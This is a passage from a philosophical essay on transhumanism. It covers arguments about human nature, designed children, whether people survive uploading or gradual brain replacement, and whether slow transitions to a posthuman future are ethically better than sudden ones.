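Kass and Fukuyama both assume that there is a human nature to protect. David Hull denied in 1986 that biology supplies one. He thought that people belong to *Homo sapiens* because of their ancestry, so traits that are universal for a while could become rare without anyone ceasing to be human. Biology also does not treat the common version of a trait as the correct one. People with a rare blood group, for example, are as human as anyone else. Hull also wondered why people should have to be essentially the same to have rights.

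The philosopher Edouard Machery agreed with Hull that there is no human essence, but thought we could keep a thinner idea of human nature. In 2008 he defined it as the properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Walking on two legs is part of human nature in this sense, even though some people cannot walk. The definition excludes the belief that water is wet, which nearly everyone holds, because people learn it from experience.

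Machery's notion of human nature is useful to scientists but gives bioconservatives little support. It describes what people are usually like, without implying that they ought to stay that way or that anyone unusual is less human. Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* quotes the philosopher Tim Lewens, who similarly concludes that the only notion of human nature biologists can respect "offers no ethical guidance" about enhancement. Lewens adds that human nature in this sense has changed often throughout our history.

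Oddly, the thin notion might exclude the traits that parents design in Edited Descent from human nature, even if everyone had them. Machery's definition includes only traits that result from evolution, and Vaccari cites an argument that engineered changes are not evolutionary, since someone makes them for a purpose. If that argument is right, designed traits might replace almost all of human nature over 500 generations. But this would not show that humanity had ended, because Machery was not trying to say what makes someone human.

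Hull's argument removes the simplest objection to enhancement, that it would destroy our essence. Other objections remain, because people can have good reasons to protect something that is neither fixed nor essential. No law of biology requires humans to love their children, but it would still be terrible if they stopped.

### Habermas on designed children

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Habermas bases his argument on what it takes to see oneself as a free person, rather than on a list of human traits. He argues that free and equal people must be able to regard themselves as sole authors of their lives, and that they can do so only if nobody else chose their inborn nature. In his view, a designed child would find her parents' intentions in her own body. He concludes that parents who chose their children's talents would damage the equality between generations.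 He makes an exception for editing that prevents serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree to it.

Parents already try to shape their children. If they want a violinist and insist on lessons, their daughter can argue with them, and at fifteen she can quit. If they also chose her genes for perfect pitch, she can still refuse to play, but she can't get rid of the ability they chose for her.

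Bostrom thinks a person whose parents chose her genes would be wrong to conclude that her life was not her own, as Habermas worries she might. He argues that she would not have chosen her genes if they had come by chance either, and that health and talent usually give people more options than they take away. He compares Habermas's worry with predictions in the 1970s that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer badly when they learned of their origins. Those predictions turned out to be false. He also argues that if playing Mozart to pregnant women were found to improve their children's musical talent, nobody would want to ban it in case the children later felt that their parents had programmed them.

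These replies work well against a prediction about children's feelings, which Habermas put forward only as something we "cannot rule out", but less well against his moral claim. Unlike chance, parents who choose a gene for musical talent may well have plans for their child. Still, Habermas seems to ask too much of authorship, since nobody is the sole author of a life that began in a family and a language they didn't choose. If the violinist's daughter tells her parents that they had no right to design her, she is already forming her own view of her life.

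The German philosopher Hans Jonas feared that today's planners would hold power over defenceless descendants. Bostrom answers that our descendants would probably have better technology than ours and could undo what we did. This may be true of later generations in Edited Descent, but a person can't always reverse an edit that shaped her brain before birth. After enough editing, her descendants might no longer want to reverse the changes.

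### Sandel on what we do not choose

Sandel, an American political philosopher, is concerned about the parents. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he argues that a good life includes gratitude for things we did not make or choose. Parents show this gratitude when they love the child they happen to get, an attitude he calls "openness to the unbidden", a phrase from the theologian William May. Sandel thinks the drive to design children and perfect ourselves expresses a wish for mastery that leaves little room for this openness. He concludes that enhancement would damage our character and our relations with each other, even if it harmed no child.

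One of Sandel's examples is insurance. Healthy people share the costs of the sick partly because nobody knows who will fall ill next. If people could choose their genes, a disability might look like someone's fault, and the healthy might feel they owed less. Sandel observes that some parents of children with Down's syndrome already feel that others blame them for not having used prenatal tests.

Kass, who chaired the bioethics council while Sandel was a member, agreed that we should appreciate nature's gifts. But malaria is as much a part of nature as musical talent is, and Kass wrote, in a passage Bostrom quotes, that "we need more than generalized appreciation for nature's gifts". He thought we also need respect for our own nature in particular. Sandel accepts medicine because it restores normal functioning, but he must then rely on the line between treatment and enhancement that Kass found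 so hard to draw.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, mostly sidesteps this kind of objection. He asks whether a posthuman life could be good and makes no claim about what wanting one would show about us. That is fair, since an arrogant parent may still give a child a gene that the child is glad to have, so Bostrom and the objectors could both be right. People can also want more years for reasons that have nothing to do with mastery, as a woman of ninety might want to see her great-grandchildren grow up.

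### Whether it could be good to become posthuman

Transhumanism needs a positive case as well as replies to its critics, and Bostrom tries to provide one. His posthumans far exceed us in healthy lifespan, thinking or emotional life. He claims that for most people now alive, some posthuman life could be good to have, though he does not claim that every posthuman life would be good.

Bostrom starts by imagining changes that almost anyone would welcome. Your bad knee recovers, you can follow harder arguments, and you would rather play the saxophone than watch television for four hours. Much later you celebrate your 170th birthday, feeling stronger than ever, and by then you have invented new kinds of art. Bostrom thinks people want such things more than they admit. In one survey, only 27% said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said it would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise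 and no alcohol to get there. These answers suggest that people's first response is a poor guide to what they want, but they are little evidence about whether people would want to live to 1,000.

Bostrom's more ambitious argument is about what we can't yet imagine. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A wise man climbs the ridge, sees lakes, forests and the sea, and tells the others that so much land must contain something of great value. Bostrom argues that posthumans could have many more kinds of thought and feeling than we can, and that it would be strange if our small range already included all the best ones. We may be like children who can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love.

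Both comparisons overlook that nobody can tell us from experience what being posthuman is like. The wise man has seen the lakes, and children can ask adults, who were once children themselves.

Vaccari makes this problem his main objection to the argument from benefit, the claim that humanity should aim at a posthuman future because posthuman lives will be better than ours. That future would result from countless choices by people who disagree about what counts as an improvement, so no one can say what it would be like. For instance, Kass expects enhancement to make everyone the same, while Russell Powell, whom Vaccari quotes, thinks gene editing could make people more varied. Vaccari concludes that an unknown future cannot give us any reason to aim at it, let alone a good one.

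Greater abilities do not ensure better lives either. Vaccari borrows the example of Cynthia from a book by Buchanan and three co-authors. Cynthia has a great gift for understanding other people's feelings and could have been an excellent social worker, but she is a con artist who sells pensioners property that does not exist.

Bostrom has suggested that something can be one of our values now if we would value it once we knew it fully. Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement but accepts milder kinds, replies that posthumans with a much keener sense of smell might enjoy the scent of dog excrement, but this gives us no reason to want our children to enjoy it. If a change would also change our tastes, liking the result afterwards shows very little about whether we should want it now. Agar compares Bostrom to a home buyer "prepared to purchase sight unseen" (quoted in Vaccari).

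These criticisms weaken the call for humanity to become posthuman more than they weaken Bostrom's modest claim that becoming posthuman could be good for most of us. We know roughly what twenty more years of good health would be like, and we could decide about the next twenty when we got there. As Vaccari notes, his objection also counts against bioconservatives who reject enhancement because they expect it to bring a dreadful future, since they can't predict that future either. But we do know what we have now, and anyone who shares G. A. Cohen's preference for keeping existing valuable things has a reason to be slow about making irreversible changes.

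### Catholic positions in 2025 and 2026

The Catholic Church rejects much of transhumanism for reasons that don't depend on predictions. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, describes human intelligence as belonging to the whole person, including the body, and calls AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) deals directly with the future of humanity. It comes from the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office, and Pope Leo XIV approved its publication.

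The Commission asks whether transhumanists and posthumanists propose something that "transforms or distorts human beings in terms of their essence". It answers that each person has an immortal soul, which organises matter into a living body. It concludes that the body is part of the person and a gift, and that we should not treat it as raw material. The Commission welcomes medical progress, but thinks transhumanists start from resentment of the human condition and suggest that people deserve acceptance only if they become more perfect. In reply, it says that dependence and vulnerability belong to every human life and that a disability can be part of who someone is, though God does not directly will disabilities that people are born with.

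Bostrom pointed out that many religious people already look forward to an extreme transformation after death, into something like a posthuman. The Commission's answer is that salvation goes beyond our humanity only by taking it up, purifying it and recreating it, so humanity is "respected as a gift from God and not replaced" (International Theological Commission). This answer is consistent, but its force depends mostly on belief in God and the soul. Someone without that belief will want to know why salvation would keep us human but radical enhancement would not.

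Pope Leo has since addressed the subject in an encyclical, a formal letter of teaching that carries greater authority. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on workers in the industrial age.

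### Replaced or only harmed

We can sort these arguments by asking whether the same complaint could apply to people who are plainly human. Sandel's could, because parents who hire tutors for a three-year-old may also have too little openness to the unbidden, and nobody thinks they have stopped being human. If Sandel is right about enhancement, it harms us without replacing us.

The same is true of most of what Habermas says. People whose parents planned their careers from birth have a grievance, but they are still human. His larger fear is that designed people might stop seeing each other as free and equal, which he thinks morality as we know it requires them to do. If nobody could take part in morality any longer, humanity might really have ended on Toby Ord's view, which ties humanity to moral agency. But believing that one is unfree is very different from being unable to respond to moral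 reasons.

Kass's contented cows could belong to either group. If a drug keeps people placid, and their children would be as restless as we are without it, humanity is badly off but still exists. If parents had permanently edited the capacity for love and longing out of the genes, the result would be closer to The Stupid Virus, in which people lose their ability to reason. Anyone who thinks humanity consists partly of its abilities could then say humanity had been replaced.

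Fukuyama's argument comes closest to being about replacement. If Factor X is what makes us human and our successors lack it, they are not us. But he says only that Factor X combines many qualities, so no one could tell when it had gone. If those qualities faded one at a time, the change would again be gradual, with no clear boundary.

The Commission's account implies clearer answers, though the Commission does not apply it to these cases. The people of Edited Descent would still have living human bodies, so presumably they would have souls, and editing could at most distort them. Uploads would have no living body for a soul to organise, so Mass Upload would replace humanity, however well the uploads behaved.

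Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity does not show that humanity would survive. He says that dignity lies in what we are and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin" (Bostrom). If he is right, the conscious AIs in Slow Handover could have as much dignity as the merged people in Merger. We therefore can't use dignity to decide which of them are humanity, though it does bear on how we should treat them.

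Bostrom also claims that becoming posthuman could be good *for us*, which would be false if the change replaced us. A wonderful life in 2300 benefits you only if you are the one living it. Bostrom thinks you could be, especially if the change was gradual, you chose each step, and you kept your memories and many of your relationships. He compares it to growing up, which changes a baby almost beyond recognition but which hardly anyone regards as a kind of death.

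## Whether people survive uploading and gradual brain replacement

Growing up is a reassuring comparison because the same living body is there throughout, but an upload has no such body. If the scan kills each person and a computer then runs a copy, Mass Upload means about eight billion deaths in a single year. Someone who thinks humanity is its abilities and aims would have to accept that all these people had died, but could still say that humanity had survived in good condition.

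Whether people can consent to such a change also depends on whether they would survive it. In *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, Walker (2008) applies a worry of Aristotle's to becoming posthuman. If I wish for my friend to become a god, and no god could be the same person as my friend, I am wishing for my friend to vanish and a god to appear. Similarly, if I would not survive becoming posthuman, my right to do as I like with my own body does not cover the change, because that right lasts only as long as I do. I could consent only to dying and letting someone make a new person from what was left, and that person would not have consented. Likewise, people who voted for Mass Upload because they hoped to live on might be voting for their own deaths.

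### The two procedures

Scan-and-copy destroys the brain to map it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps researchers now follow in animals. They record the activity of nerve cells while the animal is alive. After its death they fix the brain with chemicals, take it out and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice, software traces every cell from one image to the next, and people correct the software's mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which cells connect to which. Modellers then write equations for the cells and connections and run the network on a computer, ideally with a simulated or robotic body.

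Gradual replacement would leave the brain working throughout. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) discusses a version that uses billions of microscopic devices. Each device sits next to one nerve cell and observes it until the device can respond to every signal as the cell would. Then the device takes over and the cell stops working. The neighbouring cells keep receiving the same signals, and the process continues until no living nerve cells remain. Gradual replacement may be faster than people imagine. To replace a whole brain in 100 days, the devices would have to take over from 10,000 cells every second.

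### How far brain emulation has got

Nobody can yet upload a person or gradually replace a person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If you asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there wasn't one.

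The largest complete map of a nervous system to date is of a male fruit fly, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (3 September 2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025; final version 3 September 2026) identified 166,691 nerve cells in the fly's brain and nerve cord, which together fit into less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. Imaging took 13 months, and correcting the software's tracing took an estimated 44 person-years. Even so, only 40.1% of the connections run between two cells that the team has checked. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly half a million times as many as the fly.

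Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, they had reconstructed one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 120,000 nerve cells, and a similar piece of human cortex in which people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. The cost per cell has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, but at that rate one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

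Simulations can be much bigger than maps, because modellers can estimate connections they have not observed. In November 2025 the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* announced a model of the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million nerve cells and 26 billion synapses, the connections between them. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire that running such a model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses and cites an earlier model with 86 billion nerve cells, as many as a human brain has. Nobody has mapped a whole human brain, so a network of this size cannot be a copy of any particular person's brain.

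Work on flies comes closer to uploading. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of a whole fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues built from a real wiring map with about 50 million synapses. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model's connections do not change with experience, so it cannot form memories. That may matter little for studying how flies groom, but people would probably not want to live on as uploads that could not remember anything new.

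A wiring map also leaves out much of what determines how each cell behaves, such as the chemicals that make it more or less active. Researchers could try to fill the gaps by recording the living brain, but they have not yet recorded more than 90% of the nerve cells in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open how much of this detail a faithful emulation would need, and they do not discuss whether personality would survive. Most philosophers who write about uploading assume a perfect copy and ask whether it would be you.

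### What would have to survive

The answer depends on what a person is. Schneider (2008) points out in *Future Minds* that each of the main theories has its own implications for enhancement. The table shows what three kinds of theory imply about the two procedures.

| What a person is | Gradual replacement | Scan-and-copy |
|---|---|---|
| A living body or brain | You die at some stage, perhaps with no exact moment | You die |
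| A continuing pattern of memories, intentions and character | You survive, if there is only one successor | You survive, if there is only one successor |
| Something further, such as a soul | You survive only if the soul stays with the new brain | You survive only if the soul moves to the computer |

Schneider adds a fourth theory, that there is no self at all. Someone who believes this has no survival to worry about, but might still want the world to contain more intelligent minds.

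Kurzweil rejects the bodily account because our atoms keep changing. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The change of atoms is a good objection to the idea that you are a particular collection of atoms, but few defenders of the bodily account need to believe that. They can say that you are a living thing that replaces its own matter by eating, breathing and repairing itself, which a computer does not do.

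### Chalmers's argument from small steps

The philosopher David Chalmers offers an argument that does not start from any particular account of the person. Weir sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Surgeons replace 1% of your brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. You survive, since otherwise the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us without our knowing it.
2. Each further step is just like the one before, so you survive those too.
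3. The person with a wholly artificial brain is therefore you.
4. Surgeons could do all this faster, in minutes or even in an instant, and you would still survive.

Chalmers adds that your stream of consciousness would never break off, and that your friends and family would find it very unnatural to believe the process was killing you.

Weir objects to the second step. You could probably survive having 1% of your brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive worse head injuries, but it doesn't follow that you could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego bricks, do the same job as the brain tissue they replace, but Weir answers that this matters only if doing the same job is enough to preserve the person, which is what Chalmers set out to show. The objection seems right. People who think they are a psychological pattern already accept that doing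 the same job is enough, so they don't need the argument, and people who think they are a living body or a soul have no reason to accept its second step.

In 2012, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider raised two further objections, which Weir also reports. First, a perfect impostor would convince your family just as well, so their belief is poor evidence that you survived. Second, consciousness could continue without interruption but not be yours throughout, much as a piano piece can continue without a pause while a second pianist takes over.

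Chalmers himself gives an argument that you would not survive scan-and-copy uploading, which makes a digital copy of you and destroys the original. If someone made the copy while you were still alive, it would not be you, and killing you afterwards would not turn it into you. So you would not survive the procedure. This argument assumes that whether the copy is you cannot depend on what happens to somebody else. On Parfit's account of identity it can, because one of his conditions is that you have only one successor.

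### Why Schneider doubts that we would survive a merger

Schneider rejects the idea that we must merge with AI to survive. She has argued since at least 2008 that people who hope to enhance themselves step by step might not survive the process. She disputes Kurzweil's view that each of us is a pattern, using a case adapted from Parfit in which a machine scans your brain, destroys it and sends the data to a distant planet, where another machine builds an exact replica of you. If the first machine had failed to destroy your brain, you would still be on Earth and the person on the planet would be somebody else. Schneider concludes that the person on the planet is somebody else even if your brain is destroyed, so having your pattern is not enough to be you.

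She then applies this to gradual replacement. Suppose that at each visit to the doctor you exchange 1% of your nerve cells for artificial ones. You are clearly still you after the first visit, but after the hundredth your brain is entirely new matter, like the replica's. If the replica is not you, it is hard to see why the patient at the end would be. Yet no visit could plausibly be the one at which you died. Schneider takes this to show that something is deeply wrong with the pattern view.

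A reductionist can answer both arguments. Parfit would allow that it matters whether the astronaut's original brain survives. He would treat the hundred visits like the Garbo operations, where the question of whether the person survives has no answer in the middle cases, so no particular visit is the fatal one. But most people who might pay for such a procedure are not reductionists. They want to know whether they will wake up, and hearing that there is no answer would encourage few of them to continue.

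Schneider's worry about milder changes applies more directly to merger with AI, which adds to a mind as well as replacing its parts. Deleting a few bad chess habits seems harmless, whereas erasing someone's whole childhood would destroy much of their pattern. A chip that greatly enlarged your memory, or a new sense such as a bat's echolocation, would fall in between. Schneider warns that without a theory of which changes break the pattern, enhancing ourselves into superintelligence may be "the technophile's alluring path to suicide". It is fair to demand such a theory from anyone who promotes enhancement as a way to live longer, and Kurzweil's remarks about streams and patterns do not provide one.

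### Whether gradual replacement has any advantage

Many people would accept gradual replacement but refuse scan-and-copy because they think it would kill them and leave a copy in their place. Wiley and Koene think this preference is a mistake. Both work with organisations that promote brain preservation or uploading, but their argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They suppose that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and compare each with instantaneous replacement, in which all the artificial devices take over at once.

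Scan-and-copy differs from instantaneous replacement mainly in distance, because the new brain may be across the room. But gradual replacement also moves the brain's work from one place to another. Each device sits perhaps 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres from the cell it replaces, and over a whole brain these distances add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. Wiley and Koene therefore question why moving the brain's work a few more metres should kill the person.

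Instantaneous replacement differs from slow replacement only in speed. If survival depended on speed, there might be a rate at which replacing just one more cell per second would kill you, even though the resulting brain would be the same. Or survival might decline as the rate rose, so that one of two identical brains could be 80% you and the other 30%. Wiley and Koene find both ideas hard to believe, and no test could detect the difference. They conclude that people survive both procedures or neither, and they think people survive both. They compare a person to a book, which remains the same book in every printed copy. If the original brain also survived, they would say the person had branched into two, with neither having the better claim to be that person.

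They deny that their argument merely repeats the puzzle of the heap of sand. Everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, they say, but people dispute whether slow replacement and scan-and-copy differ at all.

This reply is good, but their argument assumes that two identical objects must have the same status whatever their histories. A perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* would not be the *Mona Lisa*, though the original might survive centuries of careful repair. People who think they are living bodies can also explain why speed matters. A body stays alive by taking in new parts while the old ones keep working, but in instantaneous replacement no new part works alongside an old one. They need not name an exact speed limit, just as a doctor need not name the exact amount of blood a person can lose and survive. But on their view gradual replacement only delays death, because it eventually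 leaves nothing living in the brain.

Walker, like Bostrom, compares gradual change to growing up, and asks us to picture someone who becomes wiser so slowly that friends notice nothing from one day to the next. But the original person might still be slowly dying without the friends noticing. Scan-and-copy preserves the pattern as well as gradual replacement does, so anyone who prefers gradual replacement only because it preserves the pattern should accept Wiley and Koene's conclusion.

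### Weir's dilemma

Weir argues that transhumanists rely on both a reductive and a non-reductive view of the person, which contradict each other. They say we should want to become posthuman because we ourselves would escape death and enjoy a far better life. If Parfit is right, this makes sense only on the non-reductive view that there is a further fact about who we are, because otherwise our own survival does not matter in the way we suppose. But when they explain how we could survive in a computer, they take the reductive view that a person is only a pattern of memories, values and so on.

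Transhumanists could keep the reductive view and reply, as Johnston does, that because survival matters, so does whatever it consists in. The philosopher Ernest Sosa supports this reply by imagining someone who loves cubes but cares nothing for solids with six square faces. This person should start to care about the solids after learning that they are cubes, rather than stop caring about cubes. Weir responds with the example of someone who values amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness. This person could reasonably lose interest after learning that amethyst is ordinary violet quartz.

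Sosa's example seems closer to how most people care about survival. The buyer wanted amethyst because of the magic, but a man who wants to see his daughter grow up does not usually want this because he believes in a soul, and he would hardly stop wanting it if he lost that belief. Weir's argument about copies is stronger. If one upload would be you but two would both be other people, Sosa has to say that making a second upload is as bad as killing you, which is hard to believe. Johnston avoids this by allowing us to extend our self-concern to both copies in such bizarre cases, but Weir points out that uploading would make these cases common.

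David Lewis tried to avoid the problem by saying that if you are going to divide, two people have shared your body all along, and both survive. Parfit objected to this. Suppose the second computer breaks down soon after the upload. One of the two people dies, even though someone with all the same earlier memories lives on in the other machine. Lewis conceded that in such a case a person could reasonably hope only that someone continuous with them would survive, not that they themselves would.

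Another response is to accept that identity depends on a further fact, such as a soul, and argue that it would go along with the upload. Nobody knows how to check this. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI will identify which procedures are safe, but if identity is independent of every physical and psychological fact, more intelligence would not reveal it. Weir remarks that religious believers can at least trust God to bring them to the next world, whereas transhumanists can rely only on technology.

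Finally, transhumanists could stop promising survival and argue instead that it is worth leaving behind someone who remembers our lives and carries on our plans. Bostrom has suggested something like this. Weir thinks it would appeal to few people, and he would rather live on through having children and writing philosophy articles. Anyone it did appeal to would also have a reason to change as little as possible, because greater changes preserve fewer of the psychological links they value.

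The dilemma is less damaging than Weir believes, because critics of Parfit have given reasons why survival could matter even without a further fact. But those critics mostly defend our concern for survival in ordinary life, so transhumanists still have to show that uploading is enough like ordinary life for it to apply.

### If individual survival is uncertain

We can't find out whether people survive uploading by trying it. The first upload would remember agreeing to the scan and would sincerely report having survived it, whether or not the original person had died. In Mass Upload, everyone would therefore take this risk at once, and nobody could check afterwards whether they had survived. Those who think humanity is its abilities could still call the result transformation. Those who accept Mass Upload only if the uploads are the same people would have to leave open whether humanity had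 survived or had ended that year. Merger raises the same uncertainty, since the people who finally drop the biological part might not be the ones who agreed to the first implant. It matters less in Edited Descent, where nobody expects to live through all 500 generations and humanity's survival doesn't require anyone to.

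## Whether a slow transition is ethically better than a sudden one

Edited Descent takes 500 generations, and parents never have a child who seems to be a different kind of being. Many people find this reassuring. Part of the reassurance comes from a bad argument: if it worked, it would show that no slow change could ever end humanity. The rest comes from advantages that slow changes often, but not always, have, such as giving people time to refuse.

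### The argument from small steps

The bad argument goes like this:

1. Humanity exists now.
2. If humanity exists in one generation, it also exists in the next, because no single generation's changes are big enough to end it.
3. So humanity will exist in every later generation.

If H(n) means "humanity exists in generation n", the premises are H(1) and "for every n, if H(n), then H(n + 1)". The conclusion is that H(n) is true for every n. Mathematicians use this form of reasoning, called induction, to prove claims about all whole numbers, so the logic looks sound.

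Yet the same form of argument also proves that a heap of sand is still a heap after every grain is removed. A million grains make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. So 999,999 grains make a heap, and so on down to zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), historians usually credit this puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC.

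The argument also works in reverse. Suppose the people at the end of Edited Descent are not humanity. Their parents were almost exactly like them, so their parents weren't humanity either. Repeating this step back through 500 generations implies that we aren't humanity. The reversed argument is as good as the original, so anyone who accepts one needs a reason to reject the other.

The small-steps premise seems true because we compare each generation with its parents, but every generation can be similar enough to its parents while the last is too different from the first. Suppose children are similar enough if they keep 99% of their parents' traits, and each generation loses 1% of whatever remains of ours. After 500 generations, about 0.7% of our traits would remain (0.99^500). Descent isn't lost this way, since anyone descended from your grandchildren is also descended from you. So the paradox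 doesn't arise for Willi Hennig, who counted an unbranching lineage as one species however much it changed, but it does for people who think humanity also requires some resemblance to us.

### What goes wrong in the argument

Most philosophers who work on vagueness reject the small-steps premise, though they disagree about how it fails. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think it is simply false. On their view, there is a last generation of humanity, and which generation that is depends on how people use the word "humanity", in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Even defenders of this view admit it is hard to believe. If epistemicists are right, small steps offer no safety, because humanity would end between two generations that looked almost the same.

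Supervaluationists think we have never settled exactly what words like "humanity" mean, just as nobody has decided to the millimetre where Mount Everest stops. It might be acceptable to say that humanity ends at the 200th generation, or at the 300th. Every acceptable choice gives a last human generation, so on this view it is true that there is one, even though no particular generation is the last on every choice. Critics find it strange that "there is a last generation" could be true when no particular generation makes it true.

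Others think truth comes in degrees. Suppose "humanity exists" goes from completely true to completely false in 500 equal steps, one per generation. On one standard version of this theory, each claim that humanity lasts from one generation to the next is then 99.8% true, and over 500 steps the 0.2% shortfalls add up to 100%. This fits the idea that humanity could fade, though it is hard to say what would make a sentence 60% true and not 61%.

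Contextualists say that when we compare two neighbours in the row, we naturally put both on the same side of the line. The line moves as our attention does, so we never find it between them. The philosopher Diana Raffman has since argued that there are several equally good places to stop applying a word like "old". Someone going down a list of ballerinas' ages from 60 could stop saying "old" at 33 or at 32 without making a mistake, but could not keep saying it all the way to 20.

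Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler instead concluded that words like "heap" apply to nothing. Anyone who extended this conclusion to the word "humanity" would have to say that humanity has never existed.

None of these accounts shows that humanity ends in Edited Descent, so we still have to judge the far end of the row by comparing it with ourselves.

### One ending, four ways to reach it

Even if slow changes can end humanity, they might still be better than sudden ones. To test this, we can compare a slow and a sudden change that lead to the same outcome. Suppose everyone ends up with a living but heavily altered brain. They remember everything they read, never feel jealous or homesick, and can't see why anyone enjoyed Shakespeare.

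In the first version, a small group releases an engineered virus that rebuilds people's brains within a week and kills one person in ten. In the second, every adult agrees after a long debate to take a treatment, parents decide for their children, and the change takes a year. In the other two, parents edit their children's genes a little further in each generation for ten generations, or 300 years. Families in the third version are free to refuse, while those in the fourth choose the same edits on the same dates because employers will not hire anyone without them.

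| Route | Deaths | Choice | Correcting mistakes | Overlap between generations | Time for values to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week, by force | One in ten people | None | None | None before the change is complete | None |
| A year, by agreement | None | Adults choose for themselves and their children | Only if doctors can undo the treatment | Too short for one generation to raise another | Very little |
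| 300 years, by choice | None | Parents choose for their children | Later generations can stop | Parents raise each new generation | Plenty |
| 300 years, by economic pressure | None | Parents who refuse harm their children's prospects | Anyone who stops falls behind | Parents raise each new generation | Plenty, but mostly towards what employers want |

The virus is plainly the worst, but slowing it down would not help much. If it took 300 years to spread but still killed one in ten people and could not be stopped, it would still be an atrocity, and would last longer. We might prefer a slow virus because doctors would have time to find a cure, but it would lose that advantage if no cure were possible.

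The year-long change avoids the killing and the force. Its main danger is that people might discover what they had lost only when no unaltered person was left to point it out. They could reduce this danger by having a thousand volunteers live with the treatment for twenty years first, and by making sure doctors could undo it. The delay matters only because of what people learn from it, so it would be worthless if nobody studied the volunteers.

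In one respect the year-long change is better than either of the slow ones, because the adults who agree to it are the ones who change. When the change takes 300 years, the people who begin it choose the outcome for descendants who have no say. Later generations can object, but they will have grown up with altered brains and may see no reason to.

Another advantage of freely chosen gradual change is that a grandmother can tell her grandchildren what it was like to be homesick, and they can decide whether to keep the feeling in their own children. This teaching can't happen quickly for us, because people take about twenty years to grow up. Even 300 years, or about ten generations, may be too fast. To move as far from us in that time as Edited Descent does in 500 generations, each generation would have to lose about 40% of what remained, and parents might hardly recognise their children.

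Time to adjust can also hide a loss. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so nobody noticed how much had been lost over a century. People who lost homesickness a little at a time might make the same mistake, adjusting only in the sense that they no longer knew what they were missing.

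The two 300-year changes happen at the same speed, so speed can't explain why the one driven by employers seems worse. Each family might wish that nobody edited their children, yet still edit their own because everyone else does. Everyone can end up with an outcome that no one wanted, so a slow change can involve less choice than a fast one.

Speed itself made no difference in any of these comparisons. When slow change was better, it was because people could use the time to refuse, correct mistakes or teach their children.

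### Reaching radical enhancement by moderate stages

Nicholas Agar objects to radical enhancement because of how far it goes beyond present human limits. A moderate enhancement improves an important ability to a level within or just beyond what is now possible for human beings, while a radical one takes it far beyond. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that adults who enhanced themselves radically might find their old lives boring and irrelevant, forget much of them, and so effectively kill off their past selves. Beings with much greater abilities might also claim a higher moral status and treat ordinary people as we treat animals. Ordinary people would no longer understand what was going on, and their scientists would hear that someone had explained the universe without being able to understand the explanation.

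In *Weak transhumanism* (2023), the philosopher Cian Brennan thinks these are good objections to changing an unenhanced adult population all at once, but not to radical enhancement itself. If one generation makes a moderate improvement and gets used to it, the next can make another. Eventually someone will take a step that is moderate for them but would be radical for us. To protect each person along the way, Brennan also requires any enhancement to be moderate compared with that person's own starting point, which doctors would measure from the age of two. Some of the improvements accumulated over earlier generations must therefore come before birth or in early childhood, before the child has formed much of an identity or any firm values. Most adults remember nothing from before they were three, so they would have no earlier self to lose.

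This answers Agar's worry that people will lose their old selves, but it does so by making many of the changes before there is anyone who can consent to them, which is what Jürgen Habermas objected to.

Brennan also wants long pauses between stages, a vote for each generation, and the option to stop. Brennan thinks society should not take a radical step, even if it is the only next step available. These rules are also meant to guard against tipping points, where one more modest step has an unexpectedly large effect. Brennan expects the pauses to keep society from becoming dependent on enhancement. That seems optimistic, because within thirty years of most people getting better memories, schools and employers would probably assume everyone had them, as they now assume everyone can read.

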